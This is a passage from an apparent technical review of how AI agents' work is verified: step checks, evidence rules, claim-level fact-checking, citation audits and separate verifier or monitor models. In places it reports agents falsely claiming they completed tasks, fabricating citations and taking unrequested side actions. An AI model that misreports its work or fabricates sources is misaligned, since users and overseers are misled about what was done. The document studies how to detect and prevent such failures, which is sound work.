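| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that fix the code | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The closing steps, where the agent is about to declare the task finished, made up 4% of all steps. With checks on only these steps, the agent solved three more of the 500 tasks than with checks on every step, at a much lower cost. But each result with checks comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance. The costs also leave out the model that identified the closing steps. The experiment shows that checking every step was poor value, but it doesn't establish that the closing steps are the best ones to check.

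Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide when a check was needed. It scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes more actions and the small model chooses among them. The table shows the main results with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, including the reported spread.

| Method | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 |
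| Choosing among three whole attempts | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Every step, agent's own model as verifier | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 |

The trained verifier's gain of 1.73 percentage points is about nine tasks. With spreads of 1.40 and 0.87, this result alone is weak evidence that the verifier helps. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount, from 72.60% to 74.27%, which makes a real but small benefit more likely. Training the verifier added only 0.27 points for MiniMax-M2.7. It mainly reduced the share of steps with extra proposals, from 12.6% to 3.4%.

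The cost of 1.09 is too low because Zou and colleagues counted the small model's running cost as zero. That model scores the proposed action at every step, including the 96.6% of steps where the agent goes ahead without further proposals. In the best-performing version, it runs twice for each score, once to write a checklist and once to apply it. Zou and colleagues also used 202 of the 500 test tasks to choose the score that triggers a check, which may have inflated the result for MiniMax-M2.7.

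Choosing a good attempt seems harder than producing one. At least one of three whole attempts succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks, but the verifier's choices solved only 75.85%. Telling the agent about the verifier can also hurt performance. When MiniMax-M2.7 was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should make them diverse, it solved only 70.2% of tasks in one run.

### Judging the work and the result separately

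Many everyday computer tasks have no official test, unlike coding benchmarks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for web tasks that gives separate verdicts on the process and the outcome.

The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on a list of criteria for the task. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. With a single verdict, a grader would have to either penalize the agent for the login requirement or credit it with a purchase it didn't make.

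The process and outcome verdicts often differ. When the verifier judged GPT-5's runs on the WebTailBench benchmark, 63.5% passed on process and only 39.9% on outcome.

An agent can also do most of a task well and fail in the final answer. One agent opened the right page of New York's transport authority and extracted the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, but didn't list them in its answer. A human annotator first gave it too much credit, then distinguished between "found the info" and "delivered the info".

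Side effects need their own check, because task criteria rarely cover them. One agent, asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart. The user would have reason to complain about that even if the comparison were perfect.

The verifier developed by Rosset and colleagues rarely accepted a failed run. When judging outcomes, it missed 1% of failures in a set of 140 runs and 8% in another set of 106. WebVoyager, an older verifier, missed 45% and 60% of failures in the same two sets. The 8% is the better guide because Rosset and colleagues developed their verifier on the first set. The verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people judged successful, so a developer who relies on it would discard many good runs.

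### When a recording is not enough

Most verifiers for agents that act through tools look at a recording of the run, such as screenshots and a list of actions. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the decisive evidence may be in a file or system setting that never appeared on the screen. Their verifier starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots before inspecting the computer itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

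*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds strict rules about what counts as evidence. Evidence is "attested" if it comes from observing the result, such as reading a file after the agent saved it. The agent's message that it saved the file is only "asserted". The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but never to establish that the agent met a requirement.

The verifier marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. If it has live access to the machine, it needs only one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, but two separate checks must agree before it marks a requirement as unmet. If something essential remains unknown, the verifier abstains.

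On recordings of web tasks, these rules left 23% of runs unresolved, and the verifier had to fall back on a simple initial judgment. With live access, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completing a task. In tests on Android phones, it wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a model that judged screenshots. Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as rejections in that comparison, and the verifier reached a decision in only 82% of runs.

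When a task changes a database, a program can compare the database before and after the run. *Fara-1.5* lists every row that changed and asks a model whether these are exactly the changes the user wanted. This exposes side effects in the database, and it produced more reliable labels than judging the recorded run.

### What carries over to factual claims

The detection and repair rates of terminal agents do not apply to research agents. A compiler reports a faulty line whether or not the agent suspected it, but no similar error appears when a research agent gives the wrong number of people enrolled in a study. Research agents may well be worse than terminal agents at checking their own work. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, models that checked their own reasoning steps did no better than models that didn't.

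The problem with passed checks also applies to agents that act through tools, because it follows from arithmetic. If an agent's claims are often wrong and its check misses many errors, a claim that passes may still be about as likely to be false as true.

The distinction between attested and asserted evidence is just as useful for research. If an agent writes "I confirmed the enrolment in the registry", a verifier should ignore that assurance and read the registry entry. This check can show that a source supports a claim but not that the claim is true, because a page with false information is still attested evidence of what it contains.

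A research agent's recording can also be incomplete. If it contains only the first part of a long article, the verifier may not find the result for pain at 24 hours. The verifier can then reopen the article, just as it could inspect the live machine, but the page may have changed since the agent read it.

Separate verdicts on process and outcome also make sense for research. An agent may search carefully and find that the only article about the trial is behind a paywall. Its process was good, but the question remains unanswered, and it should tell the doctor so. Another agent may give the correct figure of 240 from memory without opening a source. The developer would want to change that agent's behaviour even though its answer was right.

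The cost formulas apply to research agents once a developer enters their own prices and run lengths. The apparent advantage of checking closing steps is too uncertain to assume in other settings. It would be worth testing just before a research agent stops searching and starts writing, when it can still look for missing evidence.

Before an agent uses a customer identifier or a figure in a tool call, a program can check that the value appears in the data the agent retrieved. This would stop most invented identifiers but not the misread enrolment figure, which does appear in the article. Before the agent sends an email it can't take back, a verifier should also check that the article supports the whole sentence, or the agent should ask the doctor first.

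## Checking the finished answer claim by claim

An answer check tests the claims in a finished answer before the user receives it. It works on the exact wording the user will read, and it can draw on everything the agent found. If the agent's report on the painkiller trial gives the enrolment as 213 instead of 240, this check is the last chance to correct it.

Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which split biographies written by language models into short statements, each with one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. In the same year, Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta added revision with Chain-of-Verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose its mistakes, answers them separately and then rewrites the draft. Google's SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with live Google searches and judged each fact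 from the extracts in the results.

Current systems read whole documents, compare cited claims with their sources and search the web for uncited ones. Researchers built most of them to grade finished reports, but a developer can run the same procedure before delivery:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore the context that each claim lost in the split.
3. Choose the claims that need checking.
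4. Gather evidence for each.
5. Judge the claim against the evidence.
6. Revise the answer where a claim failed.
7. Check the revision.

Checking seems to work better when it is divided into steps. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark with 12,000 test cases, splits the detection of unsupported text into four steps, and every model tested did considerably better when it went through them one at a time. The models had the most trouble finding the evidence.

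### Splitting the answer and restoring context

Suppose the agent writes, "Of the 240 people randomised, 213 completed the trial. It met its goal, as patients on the drug slept longer." The first sentence is right and the second is wrong, but splitting the answer into claims badly can reverse both verdicts.

| Sentence | Bad split | Verdict | Better split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of the 240 people randomised, 213 completed the trial." | "The trial had 213 participants." | Rejected, because the registry gives 240 | "213 of the 240 people randomised completed the painkiller trial." | Accepted |
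| "It met its goal, as patients on the drug slept longer." | "Patients on the drug slept longer." | Accepted | "The painkiller trial met its primary goal." | Rejected |

The first bad split causes a false rejection, which the agent may notice when it tries to correct the sentence. The second is worse because the false claim never reaches the verifier. Even a perfect verifier would pass the sentence, and the log would show it as passed.

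*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not splitting sentences. Its verifier receives the original sentence and the full report, which it can use to identify what a word like "it" refers to. If any part of the sentence fails, the whole sentence fails, so the agent then has to find which part to repair.

Whether a verifier counts facts or sentences also affects the error rate, so two studies can report very different rates for the same text. If a sentence contains four facts and one is wrong, a verifier that counts facts records 25% wrong, while one that counts sentences records 100%. If each fact has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a four-fact sentence has only an 81% chance of being fully right.

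### Choosing claims

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, and many of them don't matter to the user. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its verifier to check key statements against outside sources, especially those about numbers, dates, places, events and people, and to skip the rest. The verifier then marks each statement as right, wrong or unknown. A statement that is only partly accurate counts as wrong.

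This rule would select "the trial enrolled 240 people" because it contains a number. It would skip "the trial missed its goal", which contains no number, date or name, even though that claim answers half of the doctor's question. A developer could add a second rule that selects every claim that directly answers the user's question.

### Three levels of citation check

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because it doesn't contain what the answer quotes or reports from it, or because it contains that material but doesn't support the claim.

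| Level | What program code can do | What needs a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Open the link, look up the article's identifier, compare the title | Decide whether a dead link was ever real |
| It contains the content | Search for a quotation or a figure | Recognise a paraphrase |
| It supports the claim | Repeat a calculation | Almost everything else |

The misread enrolment figure of 213 passes the first two levels and fails only the third.

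Even the first level catches real errors. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), language models and research agents fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated citations and fake footnotes in several reports that PwC published between 2024 and 2026.

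A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, because the owner may have removed the page or blocked automated visitors. A working link may still lead to a different article from the one the answer names, which a quick comparison of titles can catch.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), also at PwC, measured similar levels for 14 models from early 2026 or before. They gave the models research questions and had them write reports with links. A program extracted every pair of sentence and citation without using a model, and opened each link. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The topic test is looser than a search for the reported content, because a page can be on the right topic without mentioning the figure.

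| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

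A reader who clicks a few links will nearly always find a relevant page, which makes the report look more reliable than it is. Some newer models scored lower than older ones, with GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5.

The last column probably makes the reports look somewhat worse than they are. The program tests each citation separately, so a sentence that draws on two sources can fail against both. If the agent writes "The trial enrolled 240 people and missed its goal" and cites the registry for the number and the article for the result, the registry entry alone doesn't support the whole sentence. The program also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, whether or not the writer meant it to cover them. When the judge is uncertain, the citation fails. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*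 mentions one in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. With a limit of two, the cited page supported the facts in 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations. This fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The two models lost an average of 42 percentage points, while the rates for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

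Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts when they combine too many pages. Hirsch and colleagues similarly found that components that combined several pages made far more mistakes than those that handled one. But an agent that reads more pages probably also writes more sentences that rely on several of them, and the test is strict about such sentences. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that an agent needs less checking because it has searched more.

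### The agent's own documents or a fresh search

A citation check can end with the cited page, but the agent usually has other pages it could try. In the trial example, the answer gives the correct enrolment of 240 but links to an article about a different trial. The claim fails when checked against that article but passes when checked against everything the agent retrieved, which includes the registry entry. The agent should therefore keep the sentence and replace the link.

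This check is quick, needs no new searches, and can cover sentences without citations. However, it cannot detect a false page, such as the news story that gives 420.

A fresh search can find the registry entry, but it may also find the same news story or other sites that copied it. The verifier should look for the original record, not just count pages that agree.

Several evaluators check both cited and uncited claims. *ReportBench* (2025) compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds across the whole report. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found no benchmark that follows a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and then to the reliability of the source.

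For the doctor's question, it would make sense to compare every claim with the retrieved documents, then run a fresh search on the two claims that answer the question and on any claim that rests only on a news story.

### How accurately verifiers and experts judge claims

Huang and colleagues built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, that runs a new search for each claim. It reads the whole report for context, writes several search queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then goes back to each document with detailed questions, because a summary can omit the detail that decides the verdict. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

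They compared it with other verifiers on 621 sentences from research reports in five fields. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The share of unsupported claims accepted is an estimate based on the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | About a fifth | Negligible |
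| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 1% | About three quarters | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | Nearly a quarter | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | About two fifths | $0.21 |

SAFE rejected most of the supported claims because its search extracts seldom contain the evidence for a technical claim, and it tends to label a claim "unsupported" when it finds none. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake, accepting almost any claim if it found a page on the same subject, and a larger search budget didn't help.

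Checking ten related claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by more than 80%. Accuracy fell by only seven points, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as small. But the verifier accepted almost twice as many unsupported claims, which matters more than the drop in accuracy if the verifier is meant to keep errors out of the answer.

The 83.4% is probably too high, because the correct labels came partly from DeepFact-Eval itself. Experts first labelled the claims by hand. In later rounds, when a verifier's label differed from theirs, they changed their label if the verifier's evidence was better. DeepFact-Eval was the verifier in two of the three rounds.

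The verifier agreed with labels from elsewhere at similar rates, 84.6% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and raised these estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. Such a review can only raise the figures, because it leaves out claims on which the verifier and the label were both wrong.

#### Experts alone and with a verifier

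The experts were PhD-level specialists, and the reports answered questions they had proposed in their own fields. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, including 120 with an error they had inserted. The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly.

That is a poor result, since someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts were right on 87 claims, so they must have misjudged at least 33 of the 120 false ones. The task was also hard, because checking one claim can take hours and the experts had 40 to check in each report.

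The experts did much better when they reviewed a verifier's work. In the first such round, the verifier alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the experts reached 80.4% after reading its verdicts and reasons. They corrected many of their own mistakes and usually kept their correct judgments when the verifier was wrong, abandoning them on only 2.8% of the claims. After two more rounds with better verifiers, they reached 90.9%.

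The experts' 60.8% covers only the hidden claims, while DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% covers the whole test, so the figures don't show that the program is better than an expert. They do suggest that a person should review a verdict with its evidence instead of starting from the claim alone. A doctor approving the trial report would be better off with the registry entry and the relevant paragraph open beside each sentence.

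### False alarms at the end of a run

An answer check can remove sound claims as well as errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compared four ways of retrieving evidence from medical guidelines for a verifier. The verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims with each method. In the best set-up, only 50.6% of the flagged claims were hallucinations, so an agent that deleted everything flagged would have removed about one sound claim for every false one.

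Cutting the guidelines into smaller pieces helped the verifier catch 72 real hallucinations instead of 63, but it also produced more false alarms. Filtering the pieces by section improved precision, apparently because it removed passages that matched the claim's wording but came from the wrong context. A painkiller agent could similarly check a claim about one dose against a paragraph about another.

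Another remedy is to recheck flagged claims with better evidence. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests papers written by AI, one model first flags claims that seem to contradict the original paper. A coding agent then rechecks only those claims against the paper's source files, code, figures and tables, and can remove the flag. This saves work because most claims are checked only once, but it can't catch wrong claims that the first model missed, because those are never rechecked.

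Even a second check by the same system can help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems judged how closely the earlier papers they were given matched a research question. They claimed a near match 38 times, and independent checks found 26 of those claims wrong. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Removing the rejected claims would reduce the share of wrong claims from 68% to 36%. The sample is very small, but the result is better than what Kwon and colleagues found when models checked their own reasoning steps. Comparing one finished claim with one supplied paper may be easier than checking a reasoning step.

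### Revising a failed claim

The simplest repair is to delete the claim, but the agent can also replace it with text from the source, rewrite it, attach a better citation or search again. If the answer says that 213 people enrolled and the source says "240 participants were randomised", deleting the claim leaves the doctor without an enrolment figure. The agent could instead quote the source or rewrite the sentence to include the source's figure.

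*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three methods on 916 answers containing 7,926 claims. The verifier sent 3,014 of the claims for repair.

| Repair | Claims in the repaired answers | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every failed claim | 4,912 | 62.0% |
| Substitute source text where possible, otherwise delete | 5,678 | 71.6% |
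| Rewrite where possible, then try source text, otherwise delete | 6,284 | 79.3% |

The rewriting model proposed 1,686 new versions, and a final check accepted 913 of them. Without that check, the repaired answers would also have included the other 773. A developer who skips it because the agent has already "fixed" the sentence may therefore put many errors back in. The table counts claims that survived the procedure, which aren't necessarily true or useful.

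Cautious repairs can make an answer more faithful but less complete. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested three repairs on short research briefs written by a small model. Faithfulness rose from 44% to between 66% and 69%, as the repairs dropped weak claims or changed their citations. But the briefs then cited only 27% to 30% of the relevant papers, down from 38.5%. The product of the two measures rose only from 0.168 to 0.197 at best, and the paper concludes that none of the repairs beat the original draft on this combined score.

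Deleting a claim can also change what the remaining text implies. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects "pain was no lower after 24 hours" and the agent removes it. "Patients on the drug slept longer" remains and passes the check, but the doctor now reads a favourable report about a trial that failed. After a revision, the verifier should check the whole answer against the question, as well as the sentences that changed.

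Giving the whole report back to the agent with a list of problems is risky. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* that research agents are unreliable at revising reports over several turns. It seems safer to let the agent edit only the sentences that failed the check, and to have a program confirm that the rest of the text is unchanged.

### Preventing errors in the writing

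A developer can also change how the agent writes so that fewer claims fail. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, did this after building ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucinations, claims attributed to the wrong source, the state of the citations, and the share of necessary facts the report includes. Strong research systems omitted key evidence and misattributed claims even when their overall quality scores stayed the same.

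Wu then built a report writer, ClaimWriter. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims already linked to their sources. For the painkiller trial, ClaimWriter would start the enrolment section from "240 people randomised", with a link to the registry, rather than from loose notes.

Wu added ClaimWriter to three existing research systems without changing anything else. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality was largely unchanged. With changes of that size, a report in which 18% of the claims were hallucinations would have between 4% and 7%, and one that contained half of the necessary facts would contain between 60% and 85%.

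These gains come partly from prevention, because ClaimWriter avoided bad claims that a verifier would otherwise have had to reject. ClaimProbe detected errors and showed how much the old writers were getting wrong. Prevention and detection also support each other, since a sentence linked to a specific fact is easier to check than one that summarises five pages. The gain in recall is especially valuable because a check that deletes bad claims tends to reduce recall.

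The comparison may favour ClaimWriter somewhat, because Wu designed both the writer and the audit around claims linked to sources. ClaimWriter also depends on the extraction step. If that step records 213 as the enrolment, even a well-organised report will repeat it.

The links also help with later corrections. When Wu changed the sources, ClaimWriter carried the new facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods, and at a lower cost. If the registry corrected its entry, the agent could find the sentences that relied on it instead of rewriting the whole report.

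### Errors that the finished answer hides

An answer check works best on errors made during writing, such as a lost citation, a garbled figure or a conclusion that goes beyond the notes. The original pages are available and the wording is final, so the checker can compare them without knowing how the run went. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues traced, the model that writes the report introduced many of these errors.

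Omissions are much harder to catch, because the verifier needs a separate list of what the answer should contain. For the doctor's question, that list contains only the enrolment, the primary outcome and the result. For an open question such as "What is known about this drug?", someone has to decide what the answer must include, and a list based on the retrieved pages will leave out anything the search didn't find.

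*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* tested a small model and shows that most of the relevant papers can be missed before the writing starts. In its main tests, the search found 43.2% of the relevant papers and the model cited 91% to 93% of those, or about 40% of all the relevant papers. Citing every paper the search found would have raised this only to 43.2%.

Even a fresh search does little against a false source once the falsehood has reached the journals, as the invented eye condition did.

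If the agent makes a wrong choice early in the run, such as picking the wrong trial of the right drug, the finished answer may contain no false sentence. The verifier can catch some of these errors by comparing the answer with the original question, for example by checking whether the registry entry names the drug, dose and year the doctor specified. This comparison won't reveal the error if the doctor gave only the drug's name and the agent chose among five trials without saying so.

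## Using a separate model as verifier or monitor

At every point in the pipeline, the developer also has to choose which model does the checking. Either the agent's own model or a separate one can grade a retrieved page, test a note, approve an email or check the finished report. A separate model can also serve as a monitor, which watches the run and flags problems but does none of the task itself.

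| Verifier | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model, in the same context | A second look, with everything from the run at hand | It tends to leave its own text standing |
| The same model, in a fresh context | A reading without the earlier conversation | It has the same gaps in knowledge and skill |
| A different model | Different gaps | It may be weaker than the agent |
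| A small specialised verifier | Speed, and training on one kind of error | It may fail on other kinds |
| A detector that reads the model's internal activations | A warning during the writing | It cannot look anything up |

### Checking in the same context

A model can fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error either at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model replied to. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it on its own answer.

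Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − *P*<sub>own</sub>/*P*<sub>user</sub>

Here *P*<sub>own</sub> and *P*<sub>user</sub> are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

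Much of this blind spot seems to come from training. The usual training examples almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Reasoning models, whose training texts are full of such corrections, had a small blind spot or none. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent built on a reasoning model.

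It also describes planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the errors they could have caught in their own text. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Tsui also didn't ask the models to review their text, and asking might have helped.

### The same model in a fresh context

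One remedy is to start a new session for the review, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes so that the model receives its own text as if it came from outside. The measured benefit is small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session, and the difference was not statistically significant.

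In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song found that letting the reviewer ask questions and review again made the results worse. The reviewer found a few more errors, but false alarms rose by 62%, and the share of reported errors that were real fell from 30% to 20%. Song attributes this to reviewers making up errors once they had run out of real ones.

Even with a fresh context, a verifier may repeat the agent's mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

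To test whether that figure only reflected leniency, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing who had written them. Their analysis adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier would accept another model's wrong answer half the time, those ratios mean that it would accept a comparable error of its own 70% to 90% of the time.

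The habit Tsui studied can't explain this, because the verifier had no record of writing the answer. A model that misreads an image probably tends to misread it the same way again. When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. A developer who treats agreement between two such runs as confirmation will therefore accept many errors.

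These numbers shouldn't be applied to text. In a side comparison with five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, and checking "213 people enrolled" against a paragraph is probably easier than reading a scan. But the same mechanism could well occur with text. A model that confused the number of people who completed the painkiller trial with the number who enrolled might do so again when it rereads the article.

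MirageCheck, a method from Jin and colleagues, changes the question as well as hiding the first answer. The model solves the problem again without its first answer, then writes a neutral question about where the two answers differ. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image alone, and a final step decides which of the two answers this observation supports. The same model does all the steps. MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

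For the trial, the neutral question might be "What does the article say about the numbers 240 and 213?" This is narrower than "Is 213 correct?" and doesn't suggest an answer. But MirageCheck works only when the second attempt differs from the first, and in most of the cases above it didn't.

### A different model

A different model may catch errors that the writing model misses. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write the texts to be reviewed, then compared its reviews with those of GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7%.

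Variety may not explain the mixed pair's result, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, with no significant difference. GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The data are also weak. Song had to discard one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the other records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output. The result is a reason to try a mixed pair, but little more. The benefit of combining checks depends heavily on whether the two models miss the same errors, and the next section covers the mathematics.

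#### Strong agents make errors that are harder to detect

A developer might pair a strong agent with a weaker verifier to save money. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such pairings with 15 models. Each model solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, and judged the other models' solutions.

Errors were harder to detect in solutions written by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it, so its wrong solution is still coherent.

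Suppose a verifier with these two rates also accepts 95% of correct answers. A weak agent gives 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. The verifier rejects about 27 of the wrong answers and 3 correct ones, so the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 18%. A strong agent gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The verifier rejects about 2 wrong answers and 4 or 5 correct ones, so the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to just under 9%. The strong agent is still the better choice, but the verifier barely lowers its error rate, and most of the answers the verifier rejects are correct.

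Using a better verifier didn't solve this. With strong generators, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved results much, so GPT-4o had little advantage. Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, the verifiers often got their own solution wrong and then rejected a correct one.

The verifiers in these tests received only a problem and a proposed solution, with no documents. A cheap verifier that receives the registry entry doesn't need to be more capable than the agent to check whether the entry gives 240 participants. It is much less likely to notice that a well-written argument rests on the wrong primary outcome. A cheap verifier therefore makes most sense for a strong agent when the task is a narrow comparison with a source. The developer should measure the verifier's miss rate on that agent's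 own errors, because a miss rate measured on a weaker agent's errors will probably be misleadingly low.

### Small specialised verifiers

Training can make a small model much better at one kind of check. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to mark errors in mathematical solutions. Their detector, TokenHD, gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score between 0 and 1. It doesn't need the text divided into steps, and it is fast because it writes no explanation.

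Training raised the smallest model's F1 score for finding wrong tokens from 10% to 64% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model about fifty times larger, scored 55%. But on correct solutions, the smallest model wrongly marked 5% to 11% of the tokens, depending on the test set, while QwQ-32B marked less than 1%. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly marked 1% to 4%. The main tests used solutions from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and the findings by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's errors would be harder to detect.

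### Turning a run into claims and required checks

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts a great deal of effort into each verdict. Its system is separate from VeriCUA, the verifier for computer-use agents described earlier. Many verifiers read a run and return a score. In one test of such a verifier, 77% of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided which run ranked higher. The scores also didn't show what the verifier had checked.

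Agent-as-a-Verifier divides the work among six model roles, and ordinary program code computes the verdict:

1. An extractor turns the run into a graph of claims, with an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it. Program code adds the recorded tool calls.
2. A compiler lists the checks that each claim must pass. For the final result, it works from the task alone and doesn't receive the agent's account.
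3. A critic looks for a situation in which every check passes but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a check fails. Either one sends the list back for repair.
4. For each check, one role proposes a procedure, another runs it, and another reviews the evidence.
5. The code marks the claim as refuted if a required check conclusively fails, and as verified if all the checks hold. If a check is impossible to carry out, the claim is at best partly verified. A crash or a failed review never counts in the claim's favour.

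An intermediate claim can't have a better status than the claims it relies on. If *v*<sub>own</sub>(*c*) is the result of a claim's own checks, its status is

*v*(*c*) = min(*v*<sub>own</sub>(*c*), the lowest *v* among its premises)

In the painkiller example, the claim "the trial met its goal" might rely on the claim "sleep was the primary outcome". If the registry shows that the premise is false, the conclusion also counts as refuted. This rule doesn't apply to the final result, because an agent can reach a correct answer through a faulty argument.

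The compiler's restricted view matters most for catching omissions. The compiler would derive the required checks for the trial report from the doctor's question alone, so an answer that mentioned only sleep would fail even though every sentence in it was true. This is an extrapolation, because Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on programming, mathematics and security tasks, not on research reports.

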